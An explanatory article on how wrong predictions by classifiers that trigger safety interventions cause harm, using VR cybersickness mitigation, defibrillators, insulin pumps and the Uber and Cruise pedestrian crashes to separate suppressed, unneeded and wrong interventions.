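# Wrong predictions in classifier-driven safety systems: consequences, costs and detectors

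## How a classifier comes to control a safety intervention

A classifier is a computer program that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Spam filters and handwriting readers are examples. Often a person reads the result and decides what to do, but in some safety systems the result triggers the intervention directly. An implanted defibrillator sorts heart rhythms and shocks the heart when the rhythm falls into a dangerous class, and an automatic braking system slows a car when its sensors indicate a likely collision.

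A classifier-driven safety system is a mitigation loop that senses, predicts a class, acts on that class to reduce a hazard, and senses again. The actuator is the part that acts on the world or the person, such as a brake, pump, motor, electrode or display. If the predicted class is wrong, the actuator takes the wrong action or fails to act when it should, so evaluating the loop requires tracing each prediction to what the actuator does.

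It is easiest to see how a classifier comes to control a safety intervention when the loop has few parts. In *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025) built such a loop to reduce cybersickness, the nausea, eye strain, dizziness and disorientation that some people feel in a virtual-reality headset. They mainly studied security, feeding the classifier doctored sensor data and adding a detector to catch the tampering, but they first needed a working loop. The stakes are lower than in the medical and vehicle systems, because a user who feels ill when the headset fails to respond can take it off, while a patient can die if a defibrillator fails to respond.

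### From sensor to actuator

The loop starts with a sensor window, a short stretch of recent measurements. The headset tracks where the wearer is looking, how wide the pupils are, how far the eyelids are open and how the head is turned. A single reading carries little information about nausea, so the classifier takes in 90 successive readings at once. Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) also use windows. Those made by Boston Scientific keep the 10 latest intervals between heartbeats and mark each one as fast or slow, according to *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*.

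The classifier in the headset is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network suited to sequences. Its last layer produces one number for each of four classes: none, low, medium and high sickness. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of all four. For example, outputs of 0.2, 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5 become scores of 0.08, 0.17, 0.47 and 0.28.

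The class with the highest score becomes the predicted class, here "medium". More than half of the total score lies on the other three classes, but the software that controls the picture receives only the predicted severity.

The class-to-action map then determines which intervention, if any, each predicted class triggers. In this system, "none" triggers nothing. "Low" triggers a foveated depth-of-field blur, which softens parts of the scene away from where the wearer is looking. "Medium" triggers a Gaussian blur, which smears the scene more generally and reduces the visual motion reaching the eye. "High" narrows the field of view by masking the edges of the picture.

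Kundu and colleagues wrote this map by hand rather than training it on data. They drew on earlier studies of the three techniques, and their reasons show why the techniques are not interchangeable. Narrowing the view relieves severe symptoms but produces a tunnel effect that spoils the experience for someone only slightly unwell. Blurring the picture may make someone who is already very sick feel worse. A system by Uyan and Celikcan, described in *From Adaptation to Intelligence* (2025), uses different interventions. It reads brain signals and adjusts the wearer's speed through the scene, the rendering and the scene's complexity.

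Finally, the actuator carries out the intervention by showing the blurred or narrowed picture on the display. The wearer's state changes (for the better, if the map is right), and the sensors start collecting data for the next window.

### What 90% accuracy leaves out

Kundu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each of two public datasets. Simulation 2021 contains eye and head recordings from 27 people in five virtual scenes, including a roller coaster and a sea voyage. Participants rated their discomfort from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds, and the four classes are based on these ratings. The Gameplay dataset covers 35 people playing a racing game and a flight game, and its 22 features include the speed of play and questionnaire answers. Without tampering, the networks correctly classified 90 to 91% of the Simulation 2021 samples and 92 to 94% of the Gameplay samples. Only the LSTM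 trained on Simulation 2021, which had scored 91%, ran in the headset.

A single accuracy percentage does not show which mistakes a classifier makes. Engineers use a confusion matrix for this, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. The invented counts below are for a classifier that labels 1,000 windows and gets 90% of them right.

| True state | Predicted none | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
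|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 750 |
| Low | 25 | 95 | 8 | 2 | 130 |
| Medium | 8 | 10 | 48 | 4 | 70 |
| High | 4 | 3 | 6 | 37 | 50 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal and add up to 900. If the thing to detect is any sickness at all, a false positive is a window in which the person was well but the classifier predicted sickness, and there are 30 of these (20 + 7 + 3). A false negative is a window in which the person was sick but the classifier predicted "none", and there are 37 (25 + 8 + 4). In the remaining 33 of the 100 mistakes, the person was sick and the loop did respond, but with the treatment for a different level of sickness. False positives and false negatives are defined for yes-or-no questions, so they don't include these 33 windows, even though the wearer does not get the intended treatment in any of them.

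The same terms also apply to one class at a time. Of the 50 windows that were truly "high", the classifier found 37, a recall of 74%. Of the 46 windows it labelled "high", 37 were truly "high", a precision of 80%. False negatives lower recall, and false positives lower precision. Both can be low for a rare class even when overall accuracy is high, because the common class dominates the total. A program that always answered "none" would be 75% accurate on this table but would never trigger an intervention.

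In *Lightweight Cybersickness Detection based on User-Specific Eye and Head Tracking Data*, Wang, Bâce and Torres Vega (2026) rebuilt the three network designs of Kundu and colleagues, ran them on Simulation 2021 and measured accuracies of 87 to 88%. Their version of the LSTM recognised 94% of the "none" samples but only 71% of "low", 65% of "medium" and 78% of "high".

Even these figures overstate how well the classifier would work on a new wearer. Wang and colleagues cut the recordings into three-second samples and mixed everyone's together, so data from the same few seconds of one person's recording could land in both the training data and the test. When they trained their own best model only on other people and tested it on six users with a reasonable spread of symptoms, accuracy averaged 65%. The F1 score for "high", a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.00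 for all six, so with that model the loop would not have narrowed the view at a right moment for any of them.

Six is a small number of users, and some had few "high" samples to detect. But *Breaking the Modality Barrier* (Saha, Islam and Quarles, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different model, which estimates severity as a number. For people in Simulation 2021 whose data was not used in training, predicted and reported sickness had a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The 90 to 94% figures are probably too high for someone putting on the headset for the first time.

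### Loops with higher stakes

Devices whose failures can injure people use the same sequence of window, class, map and actuator. The times in the table are rough and vary with the device and situation.

| System | Classes | Action | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-reality headset | None, low, medium, high sickness | Nothing, two kinds of blur, narrower view | Seconds to minutes |
| Implanted defibrillator | Rhythm slow enough to leave alone, ventricular tachycardia, ventricular fibrillation | Nothing, pacing pulses, shock | Minutes at most in fibrillation; treatment normally starts within seconds |
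| Automatic emergency braking | Collision likely or not, often with the type of obstacle | Warning, partial or full braking | About a second |
| Insulin pump with glucose sensor | Glucose heading low, in range, heading high | Suspend, continue or increase insulin | Tens of minutes |
| Powered knee | Standing, level walking, stair descent and so on | Switch to the control settings for that activity | Before the leg next takes weight, often under a second |

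A defibrillator classifies heart rhythms largely by rules about heart rate rather than with a neural network, and doctors program which action follows each class. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* (Ersoysal, Avcı and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings that one Turkish hospital used. Between 170 and 200 beats a minute, the device only recorded the rhythm. Above 200, it tried two bursts of rapid pacing, which can interrupt a tachycardia painlessly, and then up to five shocks if the pacing failed. Above 250, it paced while charging and then moved to shocks. A fast rhythm can therefore fall into a class that triggers no treatment, like the headset's "none" class.

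In the powered knee, the classifier is further from the actuator. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) describes three layers of control. The top layer recognises the activity, the middle layer applies a control law for it (a formula that sets, for example, how much torque the joint should produce), and the bottom layer drives the motor. An error in the top layer can affect the motor even when the other two layers work correctly. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based Classification of Human Locomotor Activities for Exoskeleton Control* (Wilson, Wisdish and colleagues, 2025) tested three activity classifiers on recordings from 16 people, and all three tended to mistake running for walking. In a working exoskeleton, this mistake would select the walking control law while the wearer was running.

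### Why an advisory classifier is different

A mitigation loop has none of the protections that exist when a program marks suspicious patches on a breast X-ray. A radiologist looks at each marked patch, can overrule the program, and can spend longer on a doubtful patch. The program's marks also don't change the X-ray itself.

The most obvious difference is that no one reviews the output before the system acts on it. A radiologist ignores an absurd mark, but an absurd "high" in the headset narrows the picture, and the wearer learns of the mistake only when that happens. Any check on the output has to be automated unless the designer gives the wearer an override, which can't undo a shock that has already happened.

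A loop also has a deadline, the last moment at which the intervention can still prevent the harm. Before then, the system must fill the sensor window, compute the class, send the command, and wait for the actuator to take effect. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) and braking at 9 metres per second squared needs about 10.7 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 0.8 seconds without braking. If full braking starts later than about 0.8 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, the car hits it. A correct classification after that point can only make the crash less severe.

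Computing is often the smallest of the four delays. The LSTM in the headset needs 0.0018 seconds per prediction. Its 90-reading window spans 4.5 seconds at the 20 readings a second that Wang and colleagues give for Simulation 2021, about 2,500 times as long. The defibrillators at the Turkish hospital also spent their time collecting data. To register ventricular tachycardia, they required 30 of the last 40 heartbeat intervals to be shorter than 0.3 seconds, which takes about 9 seconds. For the fastest rhythms, which can quickly stop the heart from pumping effectively, the programmed delay was 2.5 seconds. Neither figure measures how long a patient can survive untreated. Doctors chose the long delay to avoid unnecessary shocks, since more evidence improves the classification, but collecting it leaves less time to act. A faster processor would barely shorten that delay.

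The third difference is that each intervention changes the classifier's next input. The classifier in the headset uses eye movements, and the interventions change what the wearer can see. Even the type of mask can affect the data. A mask that follows the wearer's gaze allows more visual exploration than a fixed one, according to the review *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality*. A classifier trained on people with a full view may misclassify the same people once their view has narrowed.

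*Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a case in which a brief change in heart rate led a defibrillator to misclassify a patient's rhythm, and its rules for rechecking the rhythm kept it from correcting the error. The patient, a 40-year-old woman, had a fast rhythm that started above the ventricles, a kind that usually needs no shock. Her device classified it correctly for 127 seconds. Then her heart rate jumped, and after 12 rapid intervals the device registered ventricular fibrillation and began to charge. It kept sensing as it charged, and five beats at a rate below 120 a minute would have cancelled the shock. Her heart slowed, but only into a range her doctors had set for monitoring, where beats did not count as normal, so the device delivered the shock. The episode stayed open afterwards because closing it also took five normal beats, and just six rapid beats were enough to register fibrillation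 again. She came to the clinic after six shocks.

### How mature these loops are

Defibrillators have a long record in patients. Gausz, Fodor and colleagues (2025), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection*, followed 557 people with devices from one manufacturer for a median of 2.4 years. Devices that analysed signals from one chamber of the heart gave inappropriate treatment to 3.2% of patients, and devices that analysed signals from two chambers gave it to 4.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates measure how the whole system affected patients, which a classifier's accuracy on recorded data cannot show.

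Virtual reality has much less of this evidence. Saha and colleagues did not test their model in real time, and Wang and colleagues have not deployed theirs. Kundu and colleagues ran a complete loop with 30 volunteers, but only on one roller-coaster simulation. *Toward Reliable Closed-Loop Cybersickness Mitigation in Head-Mounted Virtual Reality*, a 2026 review of 47 sources by Zamora Alviarez, Drew and Alqasemi, found systems that connect sickness estimates to interventions but little evidence on measuring the person again afterwards, reducing the intervention when symptoms fade, or responding when they persist. No intervention was consistently best, and some made it harder to see or carry out a task.

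The reviewers want tests of the entire feedback cycle, including its total delay and the consequences of its errors. They also want a user override, limits on how strong an intervention may be and how fast it may change, and a rule for ending the session. The map in the headset has no rule for ending the session. If the wearer is still "high" after the view has narrowed, it can only keep the view narrow.

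## List every possible error by the action it causes

A confusion matrix records only true and predicted classes, but the harm from an error depends on what the actuator does next. A designer can extend the matrix to actions by listing two actions for each pair of true and predicted classes: the one the true state requires and the one the class-to-action map triggers. The designer then compares the two.

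A suppressed intervention occurs when the true state requires an intervention but the predicted class triggers none. An unneeded intervention occurs when the predicted class triggers an intervention but the true state requires none. A wrong intervention occurs when the true state requires one intervention but the predicted class triggers another. This includes the right kind of action at the wrong strength, such as light braking when full braking is needed.

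The headset's four sickness classes allow 12 errors. The numbers in brackets are the counts from the invented set of 1,000 windows.

| True state | Predicted none (no change) | Predicted low (depth-of-field blur) | Predicted medium (Gaussian blur) | Predicted high (narrower view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Unneeded (20) | Unneeded (7) | Unneeded (3) |
| Low | Suppressed (25) | Correct | Wrong (8) | Wrong (2) |
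| Medium | Suppressed (8) | Wrong (10) | Correct | Wrong (4) |
| High | Suppressed (4) | Wrong (3) | Wrong (6) | Correct |

Three of the 12 errors suppress an intervention (37 windows), three trigger an unneeded one (30 windows) and six trigger a wrong one (33 windows). In 19 of those last 33 windows, the wearer gets a treatment for milder sickness than they have, and in the other 14, a treatment for worse sickness. Calling an intervention correct assumes that the map from predictions to interventions is right, which a confusion matrix cannot show.

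If one of *n* classes triggers nothing and each of the others triggers its own action, then *n* − 1 possible errors suppress an intervention, *n* − 1 trigger an unneeded one and (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) trigger the wrong one. A yes-or-no classifier has 1, 1 and 0 of these errors, and a six-class classifier has 5, 5 and 20.

### What merged labels hide

Kundu and colleagues write that an attack on their headset may stop the mitigation from triggering when the wearer needs it, or may trigger the wrong type. Their summary table, however, labels every mistake about a sick wearer "incorrect mitigation", even the three that trigger no mitigation. On the invented counts, that label would cover 70 windows: 37 in which the picture stays as it was and 33 in which it changes in the wrong way. Making the classifier less likely to predict "none" would reduce the 37 but might not reduce the 33.

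Their user study has the same limitation. Average discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 1.89 without an attack and 4.89 with one. The attack sometimes stopped a mitigation and sometimes triggered an unsuitable one, so the study can't show how much of the three-point rise each error caused. The participants also never rode the roller coaster with the mitigation switched off, so the study can't show whether mitigation under attack was worse than no mitigation.

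"False positive" and "false negative" can also be misread, because their meaning depends on which class the designer calls positive. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020), a study of software for controlling nuclear reactors, a false positive is an unsafe state that the software predicts to be safe. In the headset example, the equivalent mistake is a false negative.

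Engineers who analyse hazards already sort errors by action. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

They call the list "provably complete". A suppressed intervention falls under not giving a command, and an unneeded intervention falls under giving one. A wrong intervention falls under both, because the needed action is missing and another action happens in a state where it may do harm.

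Two of the handbook's rules also apply to the table of actions. First, each entry should name the true state of the world rather than the state the controller has inferred. For example, the handbook describes an aircraft's automatic brake engaging "during a normal takeoff". The software's inference that the plane is landing would be a cause of that error and belongs in a later step. Second, an error should be listed even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail too. The handbook lists a failure to brake after landing even though the pilots can brake by hand. By the same rule, a suppressed mitigation in the headset stays on the list even though the wearer can take the headset off.

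### Errors that change nothing and actions that come too late

Some classification errors have no effect on the actuator. If two classes trigger the same action, confusing them is harmless as long as the map stays the same. To find the chance of each action in a given true state, add up the chances of all the predicted classes that trigger it:

P(action *a* | true state *x*) = sum of P(predicted class *y* | *x*) over every *y* that triggers *a*

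*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses this sum to calculate how likely a car is to obey its safety rules. In the paper's example, the car approaches a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. It must stop for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. Suppose the classifier labels an object "object" 80% of the time, "empty" 15% and "pedestrian" 5%, and the car drives on for "object" and "empty". The car then correctly drives on 95% of the time, even though the classifier is right only 80% of the time.

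In Badithela and colleagues' method, the sum also depends on the car's position and speed, since the same label can lead to different moves in different places. Mistaking a pedestrian for empty pavement may change nothing while the car is far away, but just before the stopping point it means the car fails to stop. The object's location matters too. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes a scene with two vehicles in which detecting one is critical and detecting the other is irrelevant to the driving task.

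*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that if a system often confuses similar objects and the confusion is acceptable, its designers could treat them as one class. This makes the accuracy figure more informative. However, if a later version of the map from objects to actions gives the two objects different actions, tests on the merged class can't show how often the classifier confuses them.

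Late interventions are harder to spot because the classifier eventually gets the right answer, and a confusion matrix counts it as correct. Some insulin pumps stop delivery when a glucose sensor detects low blood glucose. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011) reports that this makes the low less severe but does not prevent it. Stopping earlier, on a forecast, works better. In a study of adults reviewed in the paper, suspending insulin on a 30-minute forecast prevented 56% of lows, and doing the same on a 45-minute forecast prevented 80%.

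A late intervention can also cause harm itself. The Italian diabetes specialists' position statement *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* warns against treating low glucose by suspending insulin, because suspension works too slowly. If a pregnant woman eats sugar to treat the low while her pump is still suspended, her glucose is more likely to rebound too high.

The designer catches late interventions by adding a deadline to every cell marked "correct" and comparing it with the longest time the loop can take to act. Interventions that stop too soon or last too long need no extra category if the designer applies the table to each new decision. An early stop then counts as a suppressed intervention in the next window, and an overlong intervention counts as an unneeded one.

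### Suppressed and wrong interventions compared

In both of these errors the person needed help and did not get the right kind. They differ in what happens afterwards.

| | Suppressed intervention | Wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no system at all | Often the same outcome | Better, the same or worse |
| New hazard | None from the actuator | Possible, from the action itself |
| Can anyone notice? | Rarely, because nothing happens | Often, but not always that it is wrong |
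| Can it be undone? | There is no action to reverse, but the lost time is gone | Depends on the actuator |
| Can the next decision repair it? | Yes, if time remains and the cause has passed | Yes, if the action has not used up the time or distorted the data |

A wrong intervention can add a hazard. If the landing aircraft's automatic brake does nothing, the plane rolls on too fast. If it brakes harder on one side, the plane may also turn off course. In the headset, blurring the picture for someone already very sick may be worse than not responding. But a wrong intervention can also be better than none. Braking lightly before a crash, when full braking was needed, still reduces the speed somewhat.

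People usually notice an action more easily than a missing one. One participant in the headset study realised that mitigations were appearing although he did not feel sick. A wearer has no such clue when a mitigation is suppressed. Even a visible intervention may not reveal an error, since a sick wearer who sees the picture blur cannot know that the loop should have narrowed the view instead.

Cars with lane-keeping assistance provide some evidence on how often a failure goes unannounced. Their dashboards show whether the system detects the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared this display with a separate camera system over 39,800 seconds of mostly difficult driving in 13 car models. In half of the periods when the separate system had low confidence in what it saw for at least two seconds, the dashboard never reported a problem. These long silences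 are avoidable, since the share was 10% for Honda, compared with 50% for Toyota and 54% for Hyundai.

When the dashboard gave no warning and the driver was not in control of the steering, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. That figure is less certain because the position readings come from the separate camera, which is noisier when its confidence is low. Yang and colleagues also point out that the opposite error, repeated false warnings, may lead drivers to ignore the warnings or switch the function off.

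Whether a wrong intervention can be undone depends mostly on the actuator. A headset can restore the full picture almost at once, but a defibrillator's shock or an insulin pump's dose can't be withdrawn once delivered. Insulin from a pump takes roughly 30 to 100 minutes to absorb, so a mistaken dose keeps working long after the classifier's output is correct again.

After a suppressed intervention, no action has changed the person's condition or the sensors before the next decision. This helps only if the cause of the error has gone. The error can recur because overlapping windows share most of their readings, and a faulty sensor or an attack can spoil many windows in a row (the attack on the headset lasted two minutes). After a wrong intervention, the classifier also has to interpret behaviour that the intervention may have changed. If a defibrillator tries pacing on a rhythm that needs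 a shock, it also uses up some of the time in which the shock could help.

### When a missing intervention is worse than no system

When people have come to rely on a safety system, a suppressed intervention often leaves them worse off than if the system had never been installed. The common defence that they are no worse off is roughly true of an implanted defibrillator, because patients could never watch for dangerous rhythms themselves, so the device didn't lead them to stop.

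In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to an event, and the other half watched the gauges and map themselves. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid knew that it could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

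The aid also gave wrong prompts on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, students averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid, compared with 83.68 without it. These totals imply that students without the aid got almost all of those six events right. A missing prompt therefore reduced correct responses by about 0.38 per event, and a wrong prompt by about 0.65. These students could overrule the aid, unlike someone in a mitigation loop without an override.

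The students' task was artificial, but drivers show a similar effect. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses "silent failures", in which a partly automated car misses a hazard and gives no warning. It cites an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after such failures than they did when driving manually.

The defence also fails when the new system has displaced another safeguard. Before the fatal crash of its test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. When the software suppressed an intervention, people had less protection than an ordinary version of the same car would have given them. The right comparison is therefore with what the people and the other safeguards would have done without the system.

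### How the default action changes the label

The default action is what the system does when no prediction calls for anything else. In the headset it is to leave the picture alone, so "no intervention" and "nothing happens" mean the same thing. They differ in an insulin pump, which delivers a steady background dose by default. If the classifier predicts "low glucose" when glucose is in range, the pump intervenes unnecessarily by suspending delivery, and the person misses insulin they need.

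Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them affects the whole table. The six errors below are for a pump with the classes "low", "in range" and "high".

| True glucose | Predicted | What the pump does | Label if the default is the background dose | Label if the default is no insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | In range | Continues | Suppressed | Unneeded |
| Low | High | Increases | Wrong | Unneeded |
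| In range | Low | Suspends | Unneeded | Suppressed |
| In range | High | Increases | Unneeded | Wrong |
| High | Low | Suspends | Wrong | Suppressed |
| High | In range | Continues | Suppressed | Wrong |

All six labels change, although the pump does the same thing in each row, so two teams with the same pump and the same data could report different rates of suppressed interventions. They can avoid this by stating the default and recording the physical action next to each label.

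The background dose is the better default for the pump, since an ordinary pump without a classifier would deliver it. These systems also return to it. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the condition in children and adolescents, describes a suspension of up to two hours, after which the pump resumes its programmed rate. In the trial plan in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump restarts its programmed delivery within 30 minutes if the sensor stops sending readings.

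With that default, a false low counts as an unneeded intervention, but it can still cause harm. Altnickel's *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (2026) describes a 10-year-old boy whose pump suspended insulin after false low readings, after which his glucose often rebounded to high levels. His caregivers gave 18 manual corrections in 14 days and often watched him for 90 to 120 minutes afterwards in case his glucose fell too far. One case can't show how common this is, and Elleri and colleagues found reports of only mild rebounds after temporary suspensions.

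A powered knee has no obvious default, because the leg needs some control settings at every step. If each activity has its own settings and none is the default, every harmful misclassification is a wrong intervention. If the designer treats the current settings as the default, failing to switch at the top of a staircase is a suppressed intervention, although in both cases the wearer steps down with the settings for level walking.

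## Compare suppressed and wrong interventions in recorded cases

Two road crashes show how these errors can injure people. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to brake for her, which was a suppressed intervention, and the employee who should have taken over was looking at her phone. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over while she was underneath, which was a wrong intervention. Both cars recorded their own data, so investigators could trace each crash from the software's label to the car's action to the injury. In experiments with powered legs, unlike in the crashes, researchers caused the errors on purpose and could vary them.

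### Tempe: braking suppressed, then held back

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, built its timeline from the car's data. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It was night, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

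| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between next lane and standing still | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
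| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency but held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0 | | | Hit her at 63 km/h |

Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked an object at her position from then on but failed to predict where she was going.

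The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still. The past positions could have corrected a bad goal, but the software discarded them whenever the label changed.

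This made the changing labels much more harmful than a single wrong label. After most changes, the software had no history to work out her movement from, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software used the goal for that class and placed her in the next lane, moving with the traffic. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person moves about 4 metres sideways in three seconds, roughly the width of one of those lanes. An unbroken record of her positions would have shown her sideways movement under any label.

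A lasting "pedestrian" label might also have helped, since the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed. The software never labeled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted the woman's path, although it still labeled her a "bicycle" when she was on foot. That last classification would count as an error in a confusion matrix, but it was the first to correctly identify the danger. Until then, the loop had suppressed the intervention, apart from a brief plan to steer around her. After that, the software's rules delayed the intervention.

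Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and plan another path, or the employee could take over. It did not alert the employee when this second began. After the second ended, the software braked if it could still avoid the crash within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

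Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, a later filing about unexpected braking, lists the risk as a collision from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them. The delay reduced unneeded interventions but made it more likely that the system would suppress a needed one.

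### Which design choices mattered in Tempe

The speeds in the NTSB's timeline allow a rough estimate of each choice's effect. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point where it hit her. Braking within Uber's own limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. A correct path prediction at that moment would have let the car stop in time without an emergency or the one-second delay.

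At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Removing the delay alone would not have produced hard braking, because the car could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and its rules then called for gradual slowing. If Uber had removed both the delay and the rule against braking to soften a crash, the car would have hit her at about 50 km/h instead of 63. Without the limit on how quickly braking could build up, full braking of 7 metres per second squared from the start would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. These estimates ignore the lag in the brakes and the extra distance she would have walked while a slower car approached.

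Uber's system switched off the car's factory-fitted Volvo emergency braking. Volvo simulated what that braking would have done in 20 variations of the woman's walk. It would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Uber and Volvo did not run both systems together because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise commands from two sources.

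The employee, the remaining safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second employee from its test cars and rarely checking how the remaining one behaved.

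The classifier kept changing its label for the object and never reached the right one. Uber's design turned these changes into a wrong predicted path, delayed the car's response to the emergency and disabled Volvo's independent braking system, which might have braked. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking cannot prevent a crash. It also left Volvo's system on and put a second employee back in the car.

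According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate for all the software changes together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from better use of them.

### San Francisco: the wrong action after a stop

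The Cruise crash involved a simpler mapping from classes to actions. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how software in the car classified each collision and selected a response. The car either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" (a side impact), and the car pulled over.

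Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an engineering review that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent. In the timeline below, zero is the moment the empty Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
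| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software labels the collision a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
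| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a restricted driving mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The events before the impact resemble Tempe. The software intervened late, sending its brake command about half a second after the woman entered the lane. Exponent calculated that braking when she entered it would have avoided contact altogether, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of two other road users colliding. It also tracked and classified her only intermittently after the Nissan struck her. The car braked because something was occupying the road ahead, rather than because the software had recognised a pedestrian.

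The wrong intervention came after the car had stopped. To locate the impact, the software relied on the object's tracked position just before the collision. The woman was so close that the car's body largely blocked the view of the lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance, and the software got her position wrong. One of the cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the impact but did not classify or track them.

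Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. This second error would have made the pull-over pointless even if the label had been right.

### Why staying still was safer

Pulling over is reasonable after a true side impact, because a damaged car that stays in a traffic lane blocks the road and another vehicle may hit it. But the Cruise car pulled over when it should have stayed still, and it dragged a person along the road. When the software cannot rule out someone under the car, wrongly staying still is usually much less harmful than wrongly pulling over.

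Staying still would also have given people time to correct the label. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Emergency crews who arrived a few minutes later asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

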